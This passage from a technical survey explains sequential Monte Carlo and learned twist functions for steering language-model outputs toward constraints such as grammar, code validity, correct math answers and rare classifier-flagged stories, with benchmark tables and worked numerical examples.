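Lew and colleagues also used SMC to find continuations that are likely under two prompts at once, with the second prompt supplying the potential. Chan and colleagues illustrate why this needs a correction, using GPT-2 with the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two prompts' token probabilities at each step favours bland openings that suit both, and so gives too much probability to "a great guy", whereas multiplying the probabilities of whole continuations favours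 "Carl Sagan". Over 200 continuations, the correlation with the model's own probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is" was 0.96 for the whole-continuation scores and 0.09 for the step-by-step scores.

To limit the loss of diversity, Lew and colleagues extend each particle in several ways and then keep N different ones, adjusting the weights so that the estimate of Z stays unbiased. They also store the network's intermediate results for shared prefixes, so copying a particle takes almost no extra computation. They demonstrate the method but don't report benchmark results.

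### Cheap checks in the proposal, costly checks in the weights

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) split the constraint into fast and slow checks in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. A grammar check is fast enough to run on every candidate token, so it goes into the proposal as a mask. Slower checks, such as running a program, go into the weights and run only on the token each particle has drawn. The incremental weight is the total probability of the tokens the mask allows, multiplied by the ratio of the slow check's score after the drawn token to its score before. If the slow check is yes-or-no, a particle's weight becomes zero as soon as it fails.

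They tested this on four tasks:

- Goals: translate a description of a block-stacking problem into a formal goal. The slow check simulates a correct plan and compares the outcome with the goal.
- Molecules: write a new drug-like molecule in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. The slow check tests whether the partial molecule is chemically valid.
- Python: write data-science code. The slow check runs the finished lines on a test case and looks for errors.
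- SQL: turn a question into a database query. The slow check tests whether each column belongs to the tables in the query.

The Python task used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the other tasks used versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The Python task had no grammar mask because the model rarely makes syntax errors in Python. Its particles advance one line at a time, so resampling compares programs at similar points.

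The table gives average scores out of 100. The score is the percentage of correct answers, except for molecules, where it is a standard measure of drug-likeness. "Weights" means the correction for masking, and the methods that use weights have ten particles.

| Method | Goals | Molecules | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 6.3 | 13.2 | 21.3 | 53.1 |
| Masking | 8.6 | 18.9 | – | 55.9 |
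| Masking, weights | 8.3 | 22.8 | – | 59.7 |
| Masking, weights, resampling | 40.1 | 20.5 | – | 59.6 |
| Masking, slow check | 28.9 | 39.2 | – | 58.1 |
| Masking, weights, slow check | 25.7 | 40.4 | 34.6 | 61.8 |
| Masking, weights, slow check, resampling | 41.9 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 62.0 |

Correcting for masking added about four points for molecules and SQL and nothing for goals. Loula and colleagues infer that masking distorts these tasks less than it distorts ordinary prose. The slow checks and resampling mattered more, although resampling added nothing for SQL. For molecules, resampling added 17 points when the slow check was in use.

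The gains over the model alone come partly from extra information. The slow check for goals uses a known correct plan, and the slow check for Python runs the code on the same test case used for grading. Comparing the last two rows is a fairer test of SMC, because both methods use the same checks and differ only in resampling.

Resampling also made each particle more useful. For molecules, full SMC with 5 particles scored 55.2, while importance sampling with 50 particles scored 38.9. For SQL, the same two setups scored almost equally, at 62.0 and 62.6. Adding particles helped most where the slow check was informative. For goals, increasing the number of particles from 10 to 50 raised SMC's score from 41.9 to 61.1.

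Llama 3.2 1B with full SMC scored 51.7 for molecules and 12.5 for goals, beating the 8B model with masking alone on both. For SQL it scored 34.8, compared with the larger model's 55.9. The slow checks took at most about 31 milliseconds per token on average. Running the language model takes the most computation because it has to extend every particle, although a graphics processor can do much of this in parallel.

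Loula and colleagues also used the logarithm of the Z estimate to compare how closely the methods approach the target distribution. They compared the methods on one representative problem from each of the four tasks, and masking without the correction was furthest from the target in every case. Resampling brought the samples significantly closer for goals and Python, but not for molecules or SQL. These results fit the idea that better sampling produces better answers, but they cover only four problems, and for molecules resampling raised the score without bringing the samples significantly closer.

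Sampling closer to the target distribution can raise accuracy only if the target favours correct answers. Chan and colleagues show this with targets that combine two language models. Better approximation mostly went with higher accuracy when the target was the product of the models' probabilities, but it couldn't help when the target was their average, because a sample from the average is correct exactly as often as the two models are on average.

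### Avoiding a check of the whole vocabulary

Masking in the proposal requires checking every token in the vocabulary, which is impractical if each check requires running a program. The rejection method of Lipkin and colleagues avoids this by drawing tokens until one passes and using the failures to estimate the total probability of the tokens that would pass. SMC remains valid with these estimates because they are correct on average.

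The number of checks depends on how many invalid tokens there are and how probable each is relative to the valid ones. If the valid tokens have total probability m, the chance that the sampler draws a particular invalid token of probability r before any valid one is r/(r + m). Suppose the valid tokens have 1% of the probability, one invalid token has 90%, and 90,000 others share the remaining 9%. The sampler then rejects about ten tokens on average before drawing a valid one, whereas a full mask would check more than 90,000. In practice, the sampler usually checked two or three. On a task where a full mask was also feasible, generating a text took 0.13 seconds with the sampler and 6.91 seconds with the mask.

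The next table compares two versions of SMC using Llama 3.1 8B, with scores out of 100. The first uses ten particles. The model proposes tokens freely, and the check only sets weights to zero. The second, Lipkin and colleagues' method, uses five particles and puts the check into the proposal.

| Task | Model alone | Masking | SMC, check in weights | SMC, check in proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 53.0 | 56.9 | 59.6 | 60.8 |
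| JSON | 68.3 | 78.1 | 86.6 | 90.3 |
| Goals | 3.2 | 18.0 | 47.9 | 52.8 |
| Molecules | 15.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| Text patterns | 57.0 | 99.3 | 79.6 | 99.0 |

Putting the check into the proposal did at least as well with half the particles. For SQL, though, the difference is within the margin of error, and each answer took 5.3 seconds instead of 2.9. SMC improved on masking only for SQL, JSON and goals. For molecules and text patterns, the check accepts a prefix only if it has a valid ending, so masking alone avoids dead ends. Masking can still produce valid outputs in the wrong proportions, but the score for text patterns, for instance, only measures whether the output is valid.

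### Grammar practice with a very small model

*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) applies SMC to chatbots for people learning English. The reply has to contain a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". The base model is the proposal. A short program gives partial replies a better score once they contain a promising cue, such as the word "enjoy", and a parser checks the finished reply for the full construction.

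With one particle and a detailed prompt, Qwen 2 0.5B produced the required construction 58% of the time. With eight particles, it did so 98% of the time, slightly more than the 96% that earlier work had reported for a model 140 times larger. When the reply also had to stay within a vocabulary of about 3,400 basic words, the success rate with eight particles was still 94%.

In a harder test, Llama 3.1 8B had to include up to six constructions in one reply. On average, it included 49% of the required constructions with one particle, 72% with eight and 78% with 32. The best earlier method, which steers a single text with trained classifiers, reached 69%. In the first experiment, however, the 8B model with 32 particles wrote only about 60 words per minute, which is slower than learners read.

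These results cover only success rates. McCurdy and colleagues always return the highest-weight particle instead of drawing one in proportion to the weights, so their outputs are not samples from the target distribution, even with many particles. Language models graded the outputs, although human raters broadly agreed with the grades on a smaller set.

### When partial texts give no warning

SMC works well when a bad choice soon lowers a particle's weight. In the PyTorch example, the mask removes nearly all the probability soon after "matrix" appears in a particle, so resampling would replace nearly all such particles with ones that use another function name.

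For many constraints, a partial text doesn't show whether the finished text will comply. For example, about one Gemma-2B text in 435 contains the word "amazing". A yes-or-no check for that word has to accept almost every prefix, because the word could still come later. If the base model is the proposal, every incremental weight is 1 until close to the end, so resampling has no differences in weight to act on, and the particles are independent draws from the base model. Eight such draws include a valid text less than 2% of the time, and a 50% chance requires about 300. McCurdy and colleagues build their rejection-sampling baseline this way, by making the program that scores partial replies accept everything.

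Using masking as the proposal doesn't solve this problem. It would force "amazing" into every text that reached the last possible position without it, and the weights would reflect the poor fit only after that. Resampling could keep the least awkward of these texts, but it couldn't change their beginnings. A late signal causes similar trouble even if it is accurate. For example, if the last line of a poem must rhyme with the first, most particles may already share the same first line by the time the rhyme fails.

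A misleading score can give worse results than no score. A program that rewards the word "enjoy" may fill the whole set with replies that contain it, including many that continue with a noun and fail the final check. Correct weights guarantee that the result converges to the right one as the number of particles grows, but with eight particles, resampling may already have discarded the better replies.

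The ideal score ψ(u) for a prefix u is its completion probability c(u). If ψ equals c and the proposal follows the exact next-token rule, every incremental weight after the first token is the same for all particles, and a single particle is an exact sample. SMC does no better than drawing whole texts and rejecting the invalid ones if every prefix has a score of 1 and the proposal is the base model. Practical scores lie between these extremes. Dang and colleagues use a hidden Markov model's completion probabilities both in the proposal and as the score, which reduces the number of particles needed. Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the score.

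## How are twist functions learned, and how accurate is the sampling they give?

A learned twist function is a neural network that estimates a prefix's completion probability or expected potential. Zhao and colleagues introduced learned twists to language models in 2024. Lew and colleagues had already steered large language models with SMC, but they scored prefixes by looking at most a few tokens ahead, which helps little when the potential is known only once the text is finished. A good learned twist can reduce the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude. Training one is difficult when the base model almost never satisfies the constraint.

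### The ideal twist and its recursion

With a twist ψ, the intermediate target gives each prefix u of t tokens a probability proportional to p(u) × ψ(u). Ideally, this would be the distribution of the first t tokens of texts from the target g. The probability that a text from g begins with u is a sum over all continuations v:

g(u) = Σ p(uv) × φ(uv) / Z = p(u) × [Σ p(v | u) × φ(uv)] / Z

The sum in brackets is the expected potential c(u), so the ideal twist is proportional to c(u). A twist only has to be right up to a factor shared by all prefixes of the same length, because that factor cancels when the intermediate target is rescaled.

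Grouping the continuations by their first token gives a recursion,

c(u) = Σ p(a | u) × c(ua), summed over all next tokens a,

with c(x) = φ(x) for a finished text. The backward table that solves this recursion for a Markov chain would be far too large for a language model, so a network has to approximate the solution.

### Using the twist to propose tokens

A twist can guide resampling while the base model proposes the tokens. It can also supply the proposal, by taking the place of c in the exact next-token rule:

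q(a | u) = p(a | u) × ψ(ua) / Σ p(b | u) × ψ(ub), where the sum runs over all next tokens b.

Zhao and colleagues call this the twist-induced proposal and prove that it minimises the variance of the next incremental weight. That weight is Σ p(b | u) × ψ(ub) / ψ(u), which doesn't depend on the token drawn. If the twist is perfect, the recursion makes the numerator equal to c(u), so every particle has the same weight. The estimate of Z is then exact, and a single particle is an exact sample.

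Computing the sum is practical if the network outputs twist values for the whole vocabulary at once, as a language model does with probabilities. The last token needs separate treatment because the potential φ may come from a classifier, which would have to run once for each candidate token. Zhao and colleagues therefore sample the last token using a learned approximation of φ, and run the classifier only on the finished texts to correct their weights.

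An imperfect twist leaves the estimate of Z unbiased but increases its variance. In the five-bit example, where the valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1, the completion probability after a first 0 is 1/16. Suppose a learned twist estimates this probability as 1/4 and is correct for every other prefix. The table compares single samples from three twist-induced proposals, including token masking, whose twist is 1 for every allowed prefix.

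| Twist | Probability of 00000 | Weight of 00000 | Weight of the other valid strings | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1 | 17/32 | 0.47 |
| One wrong value | 1/5 | 5/32 | 5/8 | 17/32 | 0.19 |
| Perfect | 1/17 | 17/32 | 17/32 | 17/32 | 0 |

The average weight is Z in every row, but the twist with one wrong value still produces 00000 more than three times as often as it should. Only using more particles can correct this.

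### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues train their twists so that each intermediate target matches g's distribution over prefixes of the same length. Their loss is the KL divergence from g's prefix distribution to the intermediate target, summed over all prefix lengths. This direction of the divergence heavily penalises a twist that gives a very low score to a prefix common in texts from g, and resampling would discard such a prefix for good.

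The logarithm of the intermediate target is log p(u) + log ψ(u), minus the logarithm of a normalising constant. Differentiating the loss gives an update with two parts:

(average of ∇ log ψ(u) over prefixes from g) − (average of ∇ log ψ(u) over prefixes from the intermediate target)

Here ∇ log ψ(u) is the change to the network's weights that most increases log ψ(u). The update raises the twist on prefixes of target texts, called positive samples, and lowers it on prefixes that are likely under the current twist, called negative samples. The twist stops changing when prefixes have the same probabilities under the current twist as under the target. In the five-bit example, a twist that starts out equal for both first bits makes the first bit 0 with probability 1/2, but under the target that probability is 1/17. Training lowers ψ(0) relative to ψ(1) until their ratio matches that of the true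 completion probabilities, 1/16.

Negative samples are prefixes drawn from a proposal and weighted by the current twist. Positive samples are harder to get. Rejection sampling provides exact ones if the base model satisfies the constraint often enough. Otherwise, the program draws a batch of texts with the current sampler and weights each finished text by its true potential. This is circular, because a poor twist produces poor positive samples, but each improvement to the twist also improves the next batch.

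### Training by classification, recursion or rollouts

SIXO (Lawson et al., 2022) trains a classifier to distinguish prefixes of target texts from prefixes of base-model texts. The best possible classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives odds of g(u)/p(u), which equals c(u)/Z, so its odds are a valid twist. In the five-bit example, the odds are (1/17)/(1/2) = 2/17 after a first 0 and 32/17 after a first 1, so their ratio is again 1/16. Like contrastive learning, SIXO needs positive samples, but its negative samples are ordinary base-model texts, which are easy to draw exactly.

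Soft Q-learning needs no samples from the target because it can apply the recursion to prefixes from any source. It minimises the squared difference between log ψ(u) and log Σ p(a | u) × ψ(ua), treating the second term as fixed. At the end of a text it compares log ψ(x) with log φ(x), so the potential φ must be positive. Only finished texts provide information about the potential, and training passes that information back towards the beginning one token at a time.

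FUDGE, by Yang and Klein (2021), continues a prefix with the base model, checks whether the finished text meets the constraint, and trains the network to predict the outcome. When a prefix can lead to either outcome, the best prediction is the average outcome, which is c(u). The prefixes can come from any source, but the base model must write the continuations, because c(u) is the base model's success rate. Each text the base model writes gives a training example for every one of its prefixes. A variant by Mudgal and colleagues replaces the classification loss with squared error, so it also handles potentials above 1.

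Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, point out that these losses control different errors. Soft Q-learning keeps the twist consistent from one token to the next, while regression on finished texts controls its overall error. Small one-step errors can compound. If each step is off by 1% in the same direction, the twist is off by a factor of 2.7 after 100 steps. Zhu and Lu prove that SMC takes polynomial time if the one-step error is at most about 1/T for a text of T steps.

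All of these methods work poorly when the base model almost never satisfies the constraint. If one in a million of its texts is valid, a training set of 10,000 texts has a 99% chance of containing no valid ones. Contrastive learning and SIXO then have no positive samples, FUDGE can reach a nearly perfect training score by always predicting failure, and soft Q-learning gets the same value from every ending. A graded potential helps because it scores some failures higher than others, which gives training a useful signal even before the first success.

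### The same quantity in reinforcement learning

With the potential φ(x) = exp(r(x)/β), which corresponds to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the logarithm of the ideal twist, multiplied by β, is a standard quantity called the soft value:

V(u) = β × log c(u)

V(u) is the maximum, over all policies for continuing from u, of the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. For the empty prefix, it equals β × log Z. Written in terms of V, the recursion for c becomes the soft Bellman equation, and soft Q-learning derives its loss from that equation.

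Suppose half the continuations of a prefix have reward 1 and half have reward 0. The average reward is 0.5, but the soft value is 0.72 if β is 0.5 and 0.93 if β is 0.1. The soft value is higher than the average because the optimal policy shifts probability towards the good continuations, and it can shift more when the penalty is small.

Zhao and colleagues compare the twist to a critic, which estimates how promising a situation is, and the proposal to an actor, which chooses what to do. A critic from KL-regularised training estimates something close to a twist. The probabilistic view adds a correction through weighting and resampling, which still leads to the right distribution if the critic is somewhat wrong. It also provides a way to measure how wrong the samples are.

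### Bounding the error from both sides

Suppose we want the KL divergence between a sampler q and a target g from which we can't easily sample. If the probabilities q(x) are computable, the two divergences are

KL(q || g) = (average of log[q(x) / (p(x) φ(x))] over texts from q) + log Z

KL(g || q) = (average of log[p(x) φ(x) / q(x)] over texts from g) − log Z

Both require log Z. The average logarithm of the SMC estimate of Z is a lower bound on log Z. To get an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues start each run with one exact sample from the target. One particle follows that sample token by token, and every resampling step keeps at least one copy of it. The other particles are extended and resampled as usual. The average logarithm of the estimate from these runs is at least log Z.

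With a single particle and no resampling, the bounds are easy to compute by hand. For the five-bit twist with one wrong value, the lower bound is the average log-weight over the sampler's own strings, −0.747, and the upper bound is the average over strings from the target, −0.552. The true value of log Z is −0.633. The lower bound falls below it by KL(q || g), about 0.115, and the upper bound exceeds it by KL(g || q), about 0.081.

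With more particles, the gap between the bounds is at least the sum of the two divergences for the text that SMC returns, so a small gap guarantees that the samples are close to the target in both directions. Both bounds approach log Z as the number of particles grows. Once they nearly meet, researchers can use them to evaluate any other sampler whose probabilities are known, including a retrained model.

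Each run needs only one exact sample, so it can come from rejection sampling even if that is slow. Without an exact sample, only the lower bound is available, and it isn't enough to determine how far even the best sampler is from the target. A sampler that always misses the same rare kind of valid text may give consistent estimates of Z that are all too low.

### Experiments with small models

Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on rare harmful outputs, which developers may want to find before releasing a model. The base model was TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that generates simple children's stories. A story met the constraint if a classifier gave it more than a 99% probability of being toxic. Rejection sampling could require generating hundreds of thousands of stories to find one that did.

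Importance sampling from the base model generally produced no valid story. SMC with the base model as the proposal and a contrastively learned twist brought the two bounds together, but only with many particles. The twist-induced proposal brought them together with orders of magnitude fewer particles. With this proposal, resampling made no noticeable difference, because the proposal already took the twist into account.

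The second set of experiments measured single samples, without the help of further particles, on three tasks:

- Toxic stories: the potential is the classifier's probability that a TinyStories text is toxic.
- Reviews: GPT-2 Medium continues "I bought this", and the potential is a classifier's probability that the review has one star.
- Infilling: TinyStories writes 15 tokens that have to lead into a given ending of 10 tokens. The potential is the probability of that ending after the new text.

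For infilling, exact target samples take very little compute to generate. If the base model generates 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample from the target distribution defined by the last 10. A single network can learn the twists for all endings by taking the ending as an extra input.

Each cell of the table gives KL(sampler || target), then KL(target || sampler), in nats. The infilling figures are averages over 2,000 endings. The last two rows show trained proposals without a twist. PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPG is the distributional policy gradient that GUARD also uses.

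| Method | Toxic stories | Reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist | 1.11, 1.07 | 0.55, 0.47 | 23.9, 8.9 |
| Soft Q-learning twist | 1.52, 1.42 | 0.94, 0.81 | 31.4, 15.0 |
| SIXO twist | 1.71, 1.98 | 0.73, 0.59 | 20.3, 7.4 |
| FUDGE twist | 3.24, 2.00 | 1.01, 0.77 | 60.9, 19.9 |
| DPG | 1.09, 1.12 | 0.72, 0.57 | 13.3, 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98, 1.32 | 1.04, 0.87 | 19.4, 14.1 |

Contrastive learning was the best twist method on the first two tasks, where training used approximate positive samples. For infilling, SIXO was slightly better than contrastive learning, probably because its positive and negative samples were both exact, but DPG was clearly the best. PPO minimises KL(sampler || target). On toxic stories it had the lowest value of that divergence but not of KL(target || sampler), as one would expect from a method that tends to drop some valid texts.

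A divergence of 0.47 means a typical review from the target distribution is about 1.6 times as likely under the target as under the sampler, which a few particles can correct. For infilling, even DPG's divergence of 4.9 corresponds to a factor of about 130. The texts were short and the models tiny, so these experiments are weak evidence about long outputs from large models.

DPG can learn a good proposal without learning a good twist function. A proposal depends only on the relative scores of the possible next tokens after one prefix, so multiplying all of those scores by 100 doesn't change it. Resampling compares different prefixes, so the same factor would fill the particle set with copies of one of them. Zhao and colleagues found that resampling with scores trained only as a proposal could give worse bounds than not resampling.

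### When the target is far from the base model

In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) made the toxic-story task harder by raising the classifier's probability to the tenth power, so that rejection sampling accepted only 0.06% of TinyStories texts. They found contrastive learning difficult in this setting, at least when the twist was a small network.

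Their remedy is to move the base model towards the target in stages. They train a first twist, generate stories with SMC, and fine-tune the base model on those stories. Then they train a new twist for the new model, which produces positive samples more often. To keep the original target, they replace the potential with

φ′(x) = φ(x) × p(x) / p′(x),

where p is the original model and p′ the fine-tuned one. The product p′(x) × φ′(x) is still p(x) × φ(x), so the fine-tuning changes the starting point but not the destination.

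With 50 particles, the stories moved closer to the target in toxicity and variety with each round, and came closer than stories from DPO and GRPO, two standard fine-tuning methods. The proposal itself improved much less. Its KL divergence from the target fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round and 7.02 after two. The acceptance rate and the average toxicity of the accepted stories imply that the base model's divergence is at most about 6.6 nats. If the reported figures are also in nats, single samples from the learned proposal were, by this measure, no closer to the target than samples from the base model. The proposal may have produced toxic stories more often while producing too few of some kinds that the target includes.

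A larger twist network might do better, but the sampler has to evaluate the twist at every token. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a trade-off between a twist with limited capacity and two forward passes per token, one for the base model's probabilities and one for the twist. The hand-written scores of McCurdy and colleagues avoid the extra computation, but they only work when someone knows which early cues matter.

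One can also estimate c(u) without a trained network by sampling several continuations of each prefix and averaging their potentials. More continuations give a better estimate but take proportionally longer. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) replaces this averaging with a contrastively trained network that needs only one forward pass. It uses this network with diffusion models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing from left to right, so the approach isn't limited to autoregressive models.

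### Twists for mathematical reasoning

In *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Feng, Kong and colleagues use learned twists to sample solutions to math problems. The constraint is that the final answer is correct, and the twist estimates the chance that the model will reach a correct answer from a partial solution. They train the twist contrastively, using correct solutions found by rejection sampling as positive samples, so they don't need labels for individual steps.

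Particles advance by whole reasoning steps. A step has many tokens, so there are too many possible next steps to sum the twist over, and the base model has to serve as the proposal. This changes which twist is best. Feng and colleagues show that the square root of the completion probability is the twist that minimises the variance of each weight in turn, from last to first.

Suppose half the partial solutions are weak, with a 1% chance of success, and the other half are certain to succeed. If the twist equals the chance of success, resampling discards nearly all the weak ones, and a success from a weak survivor has 100 times the weight of a success from the other half. If the twist is the square root of that chance, more of the weak ones survive and their successes have only 10 times the weight. When the last step completes the solutions, using the square root reduces the variance that step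 adds to the estimate of Z by about 80%.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The test used two fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each method generated 240 solutions per problem and chose the answer by vote. A weighted vote counts each solution in proportion to a score. The second row gives the best result from three other scoring models. SMC resampled at most five times, in groups of 40 particles.

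| Method | Llemma, GSM8K | Llemma, MATH500 | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.5 | 41.2 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Best weighted vote without SMC | 79.2 | 43.6 | 89.5 | 55.2 |
| SMC, majority vote | 78.1 | 44.2 | 89.5 | 55.6 |
| SMC, weighted vote | 80.4 | 46.4 | 91.7 | 60.8 |

The first and third rows use the same simple vote, so comparing them isolates the benefit of resampling, which raised the score by 2.8 to 5.6 points. These models are old and weak, and stronger ones have less room to improve on such problems.

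Further tests with Llemma on MATH500 support the theory. Using the completion probability itself gave worse results than using its square root. A twist trained on another model's success rates also did worse, as expected, since the chance of finishing correctly depends on which model is writing. Scoring each step for logical correctness didn't help resampling, because the model can take a correct step and still be unlikely to finish correctly.

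Feng and colleagues also explain why some verifiers give higher scores to short solutions. These verifiers multiply the estimated chances of success after every step, so at 0.9 per step, a five-step solution scores 0.59 and a ten-step solution scores 0.35. SMC instead multiplies the ratios between successive twists, and because the intermediate values cancel, the number of steps doesn't affect the product.

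### Does a better twist give better answers?

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound on the error of SMC when the base model is the proposal. For a text of H steps and N particles,

total variation distance ≤ √(H² × C × (D + 1) / N).

C is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next step compared with the base model. D is the largest chi-squared divergence, over all prefix lengths, from the ideal intermediate target to the one the twist defines. This divergence is related to KL divergence but is more sensitive to large ratios, and it is zero if the twist is perfect.

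The bound is loose. With a perfect twist, 100 steps and C = 10, it requires ten million particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1. But Golowich and colleagues also prove that when SMC uses the base model as the proposal, the number of particles it needs can grow at least as fast as √H, even with a perfect twist. To avoid this, they propose a step from the base model, accept it with probability proportional to ψ(ua)/ψ(u), and otherwise try again. One particle is then enough if the twist is perfect, as with the twist-induced proposal, but this method doesn't require listing every possible step.

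One test of the theory used a task where the perfect twist is easy to compute. The base model is a language model given one prompt, and the target is the same model given another prompt. As predicted, the sampling error was larger when the two prompts' next-token probabilities differed more, and when the twist was less accurate.

On most MATH500 mathematics problems, SMC with 32 particles was more accurate than picking the best of 32 finished solutions, with each method run 100 times per problem. But more accurate twists no longer went with more correct answers, and the less accurate ones often did better. Golowich and colleagues do not determine why. An inaccurate twist may happen to favour correct solutions, as masking's bias sometimes favoured correct programs.

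## What happens when the estimates of future success are wrong?

If a sampler only adds tokens, small errors in its estimates can add up over the text to a large distortion. Samplers that sometimes delete tokens, or that resample among many partial texts, can prevent this, but they need estimates within a constant factor of the true values, at least for typical prefixes of texts from the target distribution. In the worst case, no fast method can produce such estimates.

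### How small errors add up

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability. The constraint forbids c, so under the target distribution each letter is equally likely to be a or b. With k letters still to write, a prefix without a c has probability (2/3)ᵏ of being completed without one. Suppose a twist function gives this probability correctly for prefixes that end in b but overestimates it by a factor of 1 + ε for prefixes that end in a.

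Token-by-token guidance replaces the completion probability in the exact next-token rule with the twist. Here it picks the letter a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2, which is about 0.524 for ε = 0.1. In 400 letters, the sampler produces about 209.5 a's on average, while the target has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.37. In 10,000 letters, the average surplus is about 238 a's, nearly five standard deviations, and the distance is about 0.98. The surplus grows in proportion to the length but the standard deviation only with its square root, so the distance grows with ε times the square root of the length until it approaches its maximum.

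No estimate in this example is off by more than 10%, but the errors accumulate because of how the sampler rescales. The exact rule divides by the completion probability of the current prefix, so the intermediate values cancel over the whole text. Token-by-token guidance instead rescales the next-letter probabilities to sum to one, whatever estimate it used for the current prefix. Each "a" the sampler picks therefore adds the extra factor, and no later step removes it.

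The intermediate values would cancel if the twist were consistent, that is, if the estimate for each prefix equalled the average estimate after one more token. A consistent twist is the exact expected value of a slightly different potential, so guidance samples exactly from the target which that potential defines. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error in the output is then only about as large as the error in the twist, however long the text. Training a network by regression on finished texts does not enforce consistency. Some networks are consistent by construction, which may explain why they were better at guiding single tokens in earlier experiments.

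Another of their examples uses a twist that lags one step behind. The base model writes fair bits, and the potential grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) for each 1, so under the target each bit is 1 with probability 0.73. The twist gives each prefix the value that would be correct without its last bit, so it accounts for each bit only after the sampler has written it. This estimate is always within a factor of two of the correct value, but it is the same whether the next bit is 0 or 1, so it doesn't guide the choice. In 100 bits, the sampler writes 50 ones on average instead of 73.

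### A sampler that can delete tokens

To use such late information, Rohatgi and colleagues designed VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It performs a random walk on partial texts. From a prefix u, it either appends or deletes one token, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

- appending the token a has weight p(a | u) × ψ(ua), as in token-by-token guidance
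- deleting the last token of u has weight ψ(u)

The walk can only add a token to the empty prefix and can only remove the last token from a complete text. In the version with a proof, the walk also stays where it is with probability 1/2 at every step, to ensure that it settles into a stable distribution.

If the twist is perfect, the weights for appending add up to ψ(u), so the walk moves forwards and backwards equally often. If the twist at a prefix is higher than its continuations justify, deletion becomes more likely. With the lagging twist, VGB deletes a final 0 about 65% of the time and a final 1 about 41% of the time, so the ones accumulate as they should. In the three-letter example with ε = 0.1, it deletes a final a 51.2% of the time and a final b 48.8% of the time, which counteracts the surplus of a's.

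The finished texts have the right proportions because VGB walks randomly on a weighted tree of prefixes. An edge joins each prefix u to every one-token extension ua, with weight p(ua) × ψ(ua), where p(ua) is the base model's probability of the whole prefix ua. VGB's rule amounts to picking one of the current prefix's edges in proportion to weight, whether it leads to an extension or back to the shorter prefix. In the long run, such a walk visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its edges. A complete text x has only one edge, which leads back to its last prefix. If the sampler uses the true potential for complete texts, that edge has weight p(x) × φ(x), which is the target probability up to the constant Z.

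Errors in the estimates for partial texts therefore don't change the long-run proportions of complete texts. In the five-bit example, the valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. Token masking, which amounts to using a twist of 1 for every allowed prefix, produces 00000 half the time. With the same twist, each of the 17 valid strings has an edge of weight 1/32 in VGB's tree, so the walk visits them all equally often.

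VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for uniformly sampling solutions, such as the satisfying assignments of a formula. Earlier methods fixed one variable after another using estimated counts of solutions, and the errors in these estimates built up. Sinclair and Jerrum's walk can get arbitrarily close to the uniform distribution even when the counts are only roughly right. VGB uses the twist function in place of the counts.

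### How long the walk takes

Errors in the twist make VGB slower but not less accurate. Suppose every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and the text has H tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that about H² × (1 + ε)⁴ steps are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. The H² factor arises because VGB moves forwards and backwards about equally often, and such a walk typically needs H² steps to get H steps from where it began.

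If a run stops at a partial text, the sampler has to start again. With a perfect twist, the walk spends only one step in 2H at complete texts in the long run, so the sampler needs about H runs, or about H³ steps, to produce a finished text. For 100 tokens, that is on the order of a million steps, compared with 100 for token-by-token guidance. Making the walk spend more time at complete texts would reduce the total to about H², and Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that methods like VGB can't do better.

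The walk is fast only if the errors stay within a constant factor. The earlier text had 20 blocks, each of which had to be one of the 17 valid five-bit strings. With masking's twist again, the long-run proportions are still exact, but complete texts make up less than two millionths of the walk's steps, because the twist overestimates early prefixes' chances of success by a factor of several hundred thousand.

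Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that tolerates a few very bad estimates and doesn't require the true potential at the end. It assumes that the ratio of estimate to true value and the inverse ratio each average at most 1 + ε over prefixes from the target. VGB then produces most of the target's texts at no less than a certain fraction of their correct probability. For 100 tokens and ε = 0.1, a guarantee covering 90% of the target's probability still allows a covered text to be about 58,000 times too rare. The guarantee is useful for drawing many samples and picking the best, but it only weakly constrains the proportions in which texts appear.

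### Experiments with backtracking

Botta and colleagues had already tried backtracking as a heuristic. When a trained verifier rejects the current prefix, their sampler deletes the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable choices, and resumes ordinary sampling. It can backtrack only a limited number of times. They chose the most probable tokens because their tests suggested that models make more mistakes after unusual prefixes, and a comparison confirmed that this choice raised accuracy. On balanced brackets and on test cases for Python functions, they report better accuracy, diversity and efficiency than rejection sampling and other common baselines. The sampler isn't designed to match the target distribution, because it always uses the most probable tokens when rewriting. It also needs settings for how far and how often to backtrack, whereas VGB derives its deletions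 from the twist.

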